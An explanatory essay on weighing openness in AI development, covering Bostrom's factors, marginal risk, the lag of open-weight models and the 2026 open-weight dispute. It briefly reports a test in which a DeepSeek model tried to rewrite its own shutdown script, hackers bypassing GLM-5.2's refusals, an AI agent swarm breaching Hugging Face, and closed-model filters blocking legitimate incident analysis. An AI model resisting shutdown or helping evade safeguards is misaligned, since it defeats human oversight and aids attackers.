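# How to judge openness in AI development: the factors that have to be weighed

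## What can be opened, and where the list of factors comes from

Openness in AI development means making some part of the work public. A laboratory can publish a research paper, post its code, let anyone download a finished model, or tell outsiders what it plans to build next. Developers make most of these decisions. Governments make some by writing rules that bind every developer, and individual researchers make a small one each time they submit a paper. Each has to judge whether a particular model, method or plan should be public.

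In 2026 the question moved from research circles into politics. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and that performed nearly as well as the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered action against such models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. The industry replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. In October the Chinese government proposed export licences for China's strongest models, and in December the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the conditions under which it will let people download its future models.

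### Weights, open-weight models and open source

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model handles language, code or images well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. Outsiders use a closed model by sending requests to a service that the developer or a licensed host runs, without receiving the weights. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, also calls a model closed if only its developer can use it.

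A hosted service usually has safety filters that run on the operator's servers and are not included with the downloadable weights, so tests of the hosted version may not apply to the downloadable one. In late November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI reported tests of a DeepSeek model. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

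Companies often write "open source" when they mean open weights, but an open-weight release usually leaves out the training data and code. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) places AI systems on a spectrum from closed models to open-source models, whose training data, training code and weights are all public. Open-weight models lie in between. Most of the leading Chinese developers publish weights, but according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), they keep their training data, preprocessing pipelines and training code private.

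The licence has to be judged separately from what is released. Software counts as open source only if it meets ten criteria, and CSET cites Meta's Llama 2 as an open model whose licence does not meet all of them. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use of them but does not require the company to disclose how it made the models.

Which components a release needs to include depends on what the recipient wants to do. A hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines needs the weights and little else. A researcher who wants to explain the model's outputs may need the training data, and one who wants to replicate the model needs nearly everything. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) argues that even a complete release can fall short of its purpose. It distinguishes the properties of a release (which components, what licence)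 from the actions it makes possible, such as use, study, modification and sharing, and from the effects its makers hope for, such as autonomy or transparency. A release can have the properties of an open model, including a licence that lets everyone modify it, even though most people can't get the computing power to do so.

### Bostrom's paper

The list of factors goes back to 2017, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* whether more openness would be good for the world. He considered the effects of somewhat more openness than there was, rather than a choice between complete openness and none. He knew of no academic work that addressed the question directly. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest research at conferences, and the newly founded OpenAI had put openness in its name.

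His answer depends on the period. In the short term, opening existing work lets more people benefit from it at little extra cost, because software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others. He expected this gain to be small because so much was already public. The medium term is long enough for new research to reach practical use, so openness can also weaken the incentive to fund research. A firm that cannot keep its ideas to itself may invest less in developing them. He still expected the effects of openness to be good on balance in both periods.

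Bostrom uses "the long term" to mean the arrival of extremely advanced AI, at or above the human level, and he judges openness there by how it affects two problems. The control problem is how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people or institutions that such AI empowers to use it for the common good. Solving one would not solve the other, since a small group could use a perfectly obedient system in ways that are disastrous for everyone else.

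Openness might affect both problems along three pathways:

- It may speed up AI development. That would bring the benefits sooner and leave less time to prepare. He thought this pathway comparatively weak, because a marginal increase in openness would change the pace only modestly.
- It may make the race more closely competitive. If every developer has the same algorithms, a leader who slows down for safety's sake may lose the lead, which is bad for control. It also becomes harder for a small group to keep the gains of AI to itself, which many would count as good politically.
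- It may widen engagement. Outsiders can work on the safety of systems they can examine, perhaps with less bias than the people who built them, and governments and the public can see further ahead.

The paper provides a checklist of factors, with Bostrom's provisional guesses at how much each one matters. People sometimes cite it as a case against openness, and its treatment of the race does lean that way, but Bostrom calls his conclusions "tentative and preliminary" and claims only to have identified considerations that any well-grounded judgement must take into account. He measures nothing and leaves open whether several of the effects are good or bad. Part of the answer also depends on values, because somebody who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to want AI soon than somebody who counts all future generations equally.

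Weights have to be added to the list. By "openness", unless he specified otherwise, he meant the prompt release of source code and platforms and the free publication of algorithms and ideas, but the dispute of 2026 is mostly about weights. Adding them also changes the argument. In his account of the race, once everyone shares the same algorithms, the remaining differences are mainly in computing power and data. Weights are produced with that computing power and data, so a developer who releases them gives away the product of those advantages, though not the method. A rival with the weights of Kimi K3 can use and adapt the model that same day, but still needs its own data, training code and chips to make a successor. Publishing a training method does roughly the reverse, since it helps rivals train their own models but doesn't give them one they can use immediately.

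### The forms of openness

Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) divides information about AI into technical (papers, data and code) and strategic (goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards). It was written while Bostrom's paper was circulating ahead of publication. She reads Bostrom as favouring openness about strategic information in both the short and the long run, but openness about technical information only in the short run. This summary is fair, with one exception discussed below under capabilities.

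Openness about science means publishing findings, algorithms and methods. DeepSeek, for example, publicly describes the basic principles of its models and how it trains them. Such a description may help a rival less than it seems to, because a neural network's results depend on a lot of tuning that a paper does not convey. Krakovna made this point in 2016, and coding agents may have weakened it since.

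Open code covers the programs that train or run a model. The four companies that Bostrom named had all released platforms that others could use to build machine-learning systems. Code can also be open in part. Krakovna suggests publishing the code that defines an advanced AI's goal while withholding the code that pursues it, so that outsiders could check the goal without being able to build the system.

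The usual example of open data is Olmo, a family of models from the American institute Ai2. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, describes Olmo as fully open to date. Bostrom treats data much like code, but notes that a data set may contain private information about people. He adds that many data sets serve a single application and matter little to research in general.

When a developer releases a model's weights, as with Kimi K3, anyone who downloads them can also see the model's architecture and test its capabilities for as long as they like. A developer therefore cannot always choose one form of openness and refuse the rest.

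Safety methods are techniques for controlling AI and analysing its risks. In July 2026 Nvidia brought together more than 30 companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share open tools for AI safety and cybersecurity. Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* notes that Google and OpenAI had supported the letter on open weights but did not join the alliance. A firm may want the freedom to release models without wanting to share its security research. Bostrom has fewer reservations about openness in safety techniques than about other forms of openness. He calls it "unambiguously good", provided that it does not spill over too far into those other forms.

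Openness about capabilities means telling outsiders what a system can do and what its developers expect next. DeepSeek's new policy requires the company to state, with each future release, which risks it evaluated and why it is publishing. Bostrom thought openness about capabilities can help societies prepare for what is coming, but that in one simple model of the AI race, competitors take more risks when they know exactly how far along their rivals are.

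The last form of openness is openness about goals, plans and governance. DeepSeek has disclosed that an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of weights for its more capable models. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the members come from management, safety, legal, policy, product and other teams, with outside experts when needed. This kind of disclosure has little downside and gives rivals nothing to copy. Bostrom thought it generally desirable because it should favour projects whose aims many people share.

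### Four things to state first

Before weighing the factors, an analyst should state what is being opened, to whom, who decides, and what alternative it is being compared with. People who disagree about openness have often assumed different answers to these questions without noticing.

Suppose a developer has trained a model that finds software flaws better than any downloadable model, but not as well as the best closed models. Should the developer make it public?

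The first factor is what the developer opens. If it publishes only the test results, defenders learn what is coming without attackers gaining a tool. If it offers the model as a hosted service, attackers may try to use it, but the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and shut accounts. It loses all of these controls if it publishes the weights. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek evaluates downloadable models and online services separately, and it tests every candidate for open weights without the service's safeguards.

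Who gets access matters as much. Twenty vetted security teams could use the model to repair the software they maintain, with the risk that one of them leaks it. A public download would reach those teams, but also every criminal who can run the model. DeepSeek would have to consider a phased rollout for a model like this, and the two sides might resolve much of their disagreement about it by saying which audience they meant.

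Who decides also matters. Bostrom thought that one laboratory opening its own work for altruistic reasons would plausibly speed up research, because its rivals could still earn money from their secrets. He cited an economic model in which even this backfires, because the free product crowds out too much commercial innovation. A rule that pushes every developer towards openness affects the whole industry's incentive to invest, and he could not say whether it would help or hurt progress.

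Rules that restrict openness have side effects. China's draft rule, for example, would require a licence to export the core technology, including the weights, of any model that passes one of three thresholds: 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, two trillion parameters (the number of weights in the model), or a place in the world's top ten on public rankings. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that access through websites and apps would stay exempt. ChinaTalk found that by 20 October no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the computing threshold, while four had passed two trillion parameters. The draft exempts whatever is already public, so developers have a reason to release large models before the rule is final. Afterwards, they would have a reason to build models just under the limit. A single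 laboratory's decision to keep one model closed would not create either incentive.

The remaining factor is what the release is compared with. Releasing the flaw-finder looks reckless if no such model exists yet, but if attackers already have the strongest downloadable model, the release adds only the difference in risk between the two, which analysts call the marginal risk. DeepSeek's rules include this comparison, made separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews describes three tiers. A model weaker than the best open-weight model in a given area is L1 and follows the standard procedure. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed models is L2 and needs mitigation, further tests and the committee's approval. A model at the level of the leading closed models is L3,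 and the company may publish its weights only with a documented safety margin below the company's red lines.

The flaw-finder would be L2. If a competitor released something stronger next month, it would become L1 with its weights unchanged. That is reasonable in terms of marginal risk, but a little uncomfortable, because each developer's release makes the next one easier to justify. The red lines are meant to stop this, but DeepSeek relies on expert judgement to apply them and does not commit to publishing the full analysis.

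### Good for the world and good for the developer

Bostrom deliberately left out the private benefits that openness can bring a laboratory. Researchers like to publish and will choose an employer who lets them, managers can measure in-house work against outside standards, and openness brings prestige. A developer will rightly consider these benefits, but they have no direct bearing on whether the world is better off.

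There are private interests on all sides of the 2026 dispute. Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that wider adoption of open-weight models may drive up sales of Nvidia's chips. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* adds that Meta's open models undercut its closed rivals without hurting its advertising business, and that the remedies Anthropic prefers, such as chip controls and mandatory testing, favour whoever already owns the computing power. Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models, although Anthropic stood to gain from one. He wrote in a reply for the company that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition while doing nothing about misuse, since the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

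These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence from someone who does not share them. It is also easy to slip into judging openness by what is good for one country. The letter that Microsoft and the others signed is about American leadership, and Amodei's main worry is that authoritarian governments will overtake the United States. Both may be right, and a policy that is good for the United States may also be good for the world, but that second claim needs its own support.

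Put as questions, in the order in which an analyst would ask them, the factors are these.

| Question | Where it enters Bostrom's paper |
|---|---|
| What is opened, to whom, by whose decision, and compared with what? | Openness has several forms and degrees; one laboratory's choice differs from a general rule |
| What would spread anyway, and how soon? | Work published early may have diffused widely before it becomes critical |
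| Do attackers or defenders gain more? | Some technologies may make destruction cheaper than protection |
| Does openness speed up AI, and for whom is that good? | Faster development; present people against future generations |
| How much lead does the front-runner keep, and what is it for? | A closer race and the control problem |
| Who gains, and who ends up in control? | A closer race and the political problem |
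| What can outsiders check and correct? | Wider engagement |
| When should work be open, and what cannot be undone? | The best policy may change as advanced AI comes nearer |

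## What would spread anyway, and how soon

Keeping a model closed usually only delays the spread of its capability. Other developers are working on the same problems, and one of them will probably publish something as capable eventually. Some of the harm people do with a released model would therefore have happened anyway, but later.

Some commentators think this settles the matter. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. People were then debating Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete software attacks by itself and had been available only to selected defenders since April. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had caught up with the frontier.

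He was early. In July two government bodies that test AI models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3 a few days before its weights were due to be released. They gave it 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it could not use any of them to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so with 20 of the 41 on average. By late September an open-weight model did have strong skills of this kind, as *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported. So the capability did spread, and Anthropic's restriction gave defenders somewhat less than five months.

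### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-step framework for estimating marginal risk, the expected harm that a release adds. The flaw-finding model from the previous section can illustrate the steps.

1. Identify the threat. "Misuse" is too vague to assess. "Criminals find flaws in hospital software and demand a ransom" says who attacks whom, and how.
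2. Estimate the existing risk. The same criminals already have search engines, older open-weight models and whatever help they can trick out of closed ones.
3. Take stock of existing defences, such as software updates, backups and network monitoring.
4. Look for evidence that the release adds to the risk. One could give the flaw-finder to one group of testers and the best existing tools to another, and compare what they achieve.
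5. Work out how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviewed published studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology. A study can easily show that a model gives dangerous advice, but it is much harder to show that the advice is better than what a determined person could find without the model.

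These steps compare the world with the release to the world without it at the time of release, but both keep changing afterward. If another developer would have published an equally capable model five months later, the two worlds are much alike from the sixth month on. The marginal risk of the release is then about zero, even if criminals still use the model every day. An analyst therefore also needs to estimate how soon the capability would have become available without the release.

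### How capability spreads without publication

Rivals can work out a laboratory's advance for themselves. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance, and the others identify what changed, reverse-engineer it and close the gap. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. By then every major laboratory was publishing research on using more computing power when a model answers, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Rivals also learned from o1-preview that the approach worked, which OpenAI could hardly conceal while selling the product.

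Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. A researcher whose contract stops her from taking code will still remember which experiments failed. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in 2023, and by the end of that year it had published open-weight models that competed with much larger ones.

Theft is different because the thief gets the finished model at once. A state that steals weights will probably keep them to itself. The capability would then have spread to the kind of actor that a closed release was meant to exclude, but the theft would not show up in measurements of open-weight models. A leak can also make a model public, as when somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online in March 2023, about a week after Meta announced that approved researchers could have them.

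Cheaper computing spreads capability further once a model is public. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more specialised chips for serving it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. So most people who download the strongest models can't run them, though they can rent access from a company that does. This barrier doesn't last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

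### Distillation and the dispute over it

The route politicians argue about most is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without obtaining the stronger model's weights.

Anthropic argues that distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch, and so lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would ordinarily allow. It thinks this can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 rated the results lower, saying that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on select benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models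 are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was once true but no longer consistently is, and gives as a counterexample the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The complaint that distillation produces poor copies conflicts with the complaint that it spreads dangerous capabilities. If the copies lack most of the original model's abilities, distillation spreads little dangerous capability and there is less reason to restrict it. If they are nearly as good as the original, people can copy a closed model's capabilities through the ordinary access its developer provides.

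*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) argues that distillation gets too much credit for helping laboratories catch up. Much of current training uses environments, which are practice tasks with software that checks whether the model has succeeded. Lambert says the leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and the laboratories that follow them, often Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Blocking distillation would not stop those purchases.

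The test results do not show which of these accounts is right. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at building exploits. That is plausible, since a distilled model can only learn from the answers its teacher gives, and American companies filter requests for exploits. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber skills than overall. Outsiders cannot tell how much of either model came from distillation, because Chinese developers mostly keep their training data private.

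### How to measure the lag

Together, these routes determine the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. One measures the lag by finding the first closed model that scored as high as the open model and counting the time between the two releases.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. It grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release cuts it back, so a figure from a release day makes open models look better than an average over several months does.

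Epoch AI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models on average. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and measures the time since the leading model was last not significantly better. It compares models using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In October 2025, it put the average lag since January 2023 at three months. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months.

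The government institutes run the tests themselves. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, on nine benchmarks in five fields. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, tests only cyber skills, first on 70 narrow tasks and then on simulated company networks. Epoch later built a cyber version of its index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the results.

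| Source and date | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all fields | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
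| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 months |

### Why the figures differ

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary partly with the rule for what counts as a match. Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. It calculates that its estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher.

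The choice of tests matters more. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with closed models about two months old, while CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both results can be right for the tests used. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5, the strongest closed model in the comparison, scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them based on V4 Pro's scores.

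The same pattern appears across a larger set of 17 benchmarks with results up to 2026. Open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The most likely explanation is that their developers train harder towards the public tests. Some of the difference may come from hosting, because private testers often use open models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is. Hosting problems can't explain CAISI's result, since CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

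The lag is also longer on longer tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February on its narrow tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model from November 2025. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer networks to test on than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan, though either weakness would matter to an attacker.

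The estimates for cyber skills are fairly close together. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* adds another, 5.7 months, from a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks and ten security professionals. Estimates vary from four to seven months depending on the model, the tasks and the date, and an analyst could reasonably start from six. Four months is a fair guess for a general chatbot, but eight or more is a safer assumption for long or unfamiliar work.

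It is harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber for open models released between January and September 2025, so it has narrowed in that domain. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models took half as long in each era as in the previous one to match the era's first leading closed model. But that trend rests on three points, and the era boundaries were chosen in hindsight. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend line of one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He didn't believe it, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka measured the 93-day lag on that date, using another index from the same company.

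### Unreleased models and gaps that are still open

All these measurements count from a closed model's public release, although the capability exists from the day training ends. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Mythos, assuming its training ended in mid-February 2026. Adding 114 days to a measured lag of four months would give nearly eight months. Open developers also delay their releases, so the true addition is somewhat smaller. Leading companies also keep some of their strongest models private, and the measurements exclude those.

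Which gap to use depends on the purpose. The gap between public models is the right one for estimating what a release adds to an attacker's options, because he can't use a model that is still inside a laboratory. The longer gap matters for defenders, because they can start preparing as soon as the developer tells them what is coming.

It is also hard to predict the next lag from past ones, because a lag can be measured only once an open model has caught up, so the figures cover only gaps that have already closed. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that closed models made in April 2026. A capability that depends on scarce data or a very large training run might take much longer to spread than earlier ones.

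### What could lengthen the lag

Chip controls are the most direct way to slow the spread of advanced AI. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, whose own factories make far fewer, and Anthropic wants stricter enforcement against smuggling and other workarounds. Chinese companies could also legally rent American chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to rented chips abroad.

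It is uncertain how much this would lengthen the lag, because following takes less computing power than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, although Epoch calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on Epoch's index. A developer that can do this can withstand some shortage of chips, but it would still have fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers.

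The controls also affect only some of the developers who publish weights. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out on 1 December. If Chinese developers slowed down or stopped publishing, open models like Ergo would still appear, perhaps six months after the closed ones instead of two or three months. The export licences China has proposed could have a similar effect without slowing Chinese research.

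Limits on distillation could work through contracts, lawsuits or technical measures, such as closing accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests. Stopping distillation would add months to the lag if Anthropic is right about how much it contributes, but if Lambert is right, followers would go on buying the environments they need, at least for programming. He expects open models to have more trouble with specialised work in fields such as law, accounting and health care, where the data are more often private, so the lag there could grow without any new policy.

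### What a few months cost

Suppose closed models reached a dangerous capability two months ago, and open models usually take seven months to follow. A developer who publishes an open model with that capability today brings its open availability forward by five months. If free availability causes 2 units of extra expected harm a month, the release costs

5 months × 2 units a month = 10 units.

If a released model does 2 units of damage a month, and somebody else's model would be doing the same damage after five months anyway, the release is responsible for 10 units. The benefits should be counted the same way. If researchers and businesses gain 3 units a month from the model, the release should get credit for only 15.

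The five-month lag is the weakest number in this calculation. Suppose there is an even chance that the next equally capable model arrives after 5 months or, because chip controls slow development more than expected, after 24. The expected advance is then 14.5 months and the expected harm is 29 units, nearly three times the first answer. Using only the typical lag misses this, because most of the expected harm comes from the case in which the capability would not have spread soon.

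Harm is probably greatest in the early months, while defenders are still repairing what the model can break. For a rare catastrophe, harm has to be measured as a probability. A 0.1% chance each month comes to about 0.5% over five months. That risk matters even if the same weapon would have been available half a year later, because somebody could use it in the meantime.

### The shifting baseline

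One objection to judging releases this way is that each public model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Suppose five developers publish in turn, and each release helps the next developer, so that each brings open availability forward by another three months. Reviewers would count only three months for each release, but by the fifth, the capability has arrived 15 months earlier than it would have if nobody had published. At 2 units of harm a month, that is 30 units, of which the fifth developer's reviewers would count only 6. DeepSeek's rules have the same weakness, as the previous section noted, because a rival's release can move a model into a less demanding tier.

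Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the months add up only if the releases build on one another. If the fifth developer learned nothing from the other four, its model arrives three months early, as predicted in its review. Real cases probably fall in between, since developers study and adapt each other's models but also do much of the work themselves. Open models also still trail closed ones, so catching up faster cannot make a capability public before closed models have it. Since the lag is four to eight months, an advance of 15 months might seem impossible.

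That last reply is weaker than it looks, because the lag is short partly due to developers publishing. Nobody has measured how long it would be if they all stopped, and it could well be longer than 15 months.

A better reply is that reviewers misapply the method. A release that helps others build stronger models causes part of what those models do, and reviewers should count that part in Kapoor and colleagues' fourth step. They should also count the benefits, which arrive 15 months early too. Reviewers can only guess what strangers will build on a model, so there is a case for adding a limit that stays fixed when a rival publishes. The drawback is that once somebody else has crossed the limit, a developer who stays within it gives up the benefits of a release and prevents very little harm.

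How much weight the objection carries depends on who is deciding. A single laboratory cannot undo its rivals' releases and is right to take them as given. A government writing a rule for every developer should instead compare its options with a world in which none of the five developers had published, because its rule determines whether those releases happen. But a government can bind only the developers under its jurisdiction. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and accepts that the tests would have to be global, and include China, to be effective.

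## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A skill such as finding software flaws produces both the harm of a release and much of its benefit. A criminal who finds a flaw in a hospital's software can break in, but if the software company's staff find it first, they can repair it. The offence-defence balance describes whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders.

Computer security researchers who find a flaw have long had to decide whether to publish it. Publishing usually helps defenders, because the software's maker can send one fix to every user over the internet, and because a flaw that everyone knows about is harder to ignore. Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) compares software with fields where this works less well. If somebody publishes a weakness in a common lock, a locksmith has to visit every door that has one. A defence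 against an altered pathogen may take years to develop, and no update can protect a city from a nuclear weapon. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers adopted from computer security the belief that disclosure favours defence, and they warn against assuming that it holds for AI.

They were writing about research papers, but a published model can also do part of the work that a paper only describes. An attacker therefore needs less skill to benefit from it, and a defender can use it to find the flaw and write the fix.

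### What to ask about a capability

An analyst should first ask how many attackers lack only the capability that publication would give them. Publication makes no difference to an attacker who already has the capability or could not use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range between these two cases a "Goldilocks zone". For the flaw-finding model from the earlier sections, an intelligence agency with its own experts is above the zone, and a teenager with no way to collect a ransom is probably below it. A gang that already extorts companies but has nobody who can find new flaws is inside it.

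In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model can supply much of the first two and save some time, but the attacker has to supply the rest. Better models therefore extend the benefit to less capable attackers, but only up to a point.

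Nobody has counted the attackers who depend on open-source AI. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easy it was to bypass the refusals of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had just released. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at the company Dream found in August that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. So attackers want these tools and some use them, but neither report estimates how many could not have attacked without them.

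The analyst also needs to know how fast defenders can build a defence and how fast they can install it, since the two can differ a great deal. In early 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users in a single update. On other systems, a fix may exist for years before anyone installs it. The software developer jyn points out in *a year to fix security* that a repaired version of Linux doesn't protect a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. Operators of such systems may have to send somebody to the site, or update a few machines at a time to avoid an outage.

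Defenders may not need open weights. If twenty vetted teams can do most of the repairs through a hosted service, publishing the weights adds little to the defence. It adds more if many defenders can't pass the vetting, can't send their data to another company, or find that the service's filters block their work.

### The letter and the reply

The two best-known statements in this dispute are the letter on open weights and Dario Amodei's reply for Anthropic. Microsoft and 24 other organisations, including Nvidia, Mozilla and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, published the letter on 24 July 2026. Amodei's reply followed on 27 July.

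The two sides agree on more than the public quarrel suggested. The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The two sides disagree about models that do have such capabilities, and that disagreement depends on two premises.

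The signatories argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and that open models let many teams find and repair flaws. They also argue that openness improves safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful work, because more people can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop protections for it, much as openness has made some software more secure.

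Amodei denies that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The signatories wrote only that safety "may depend" on letting more people test models, so "necessarily" is his word, and he is answering a stronger claim than theirs. But their conclusion needs the stronger claim, or something close to it. If a model has dangerous capabilities, attackers also gain from its release, so showing that defenders gain isn't enough.

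Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle whether attackers or defenders gain more, though it can settle only part of the question. A test can measure how well a model attacks a browser, but the balance also depends on how quickly hospitals install updates, which no test of the model can measure.

### Does broad access help defenders more?

The signatories' best evidence came from one of them, Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into parts of the company's internal systems. Its staff wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. They first tried leading closed models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident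 disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords and keys in it, inside the company.

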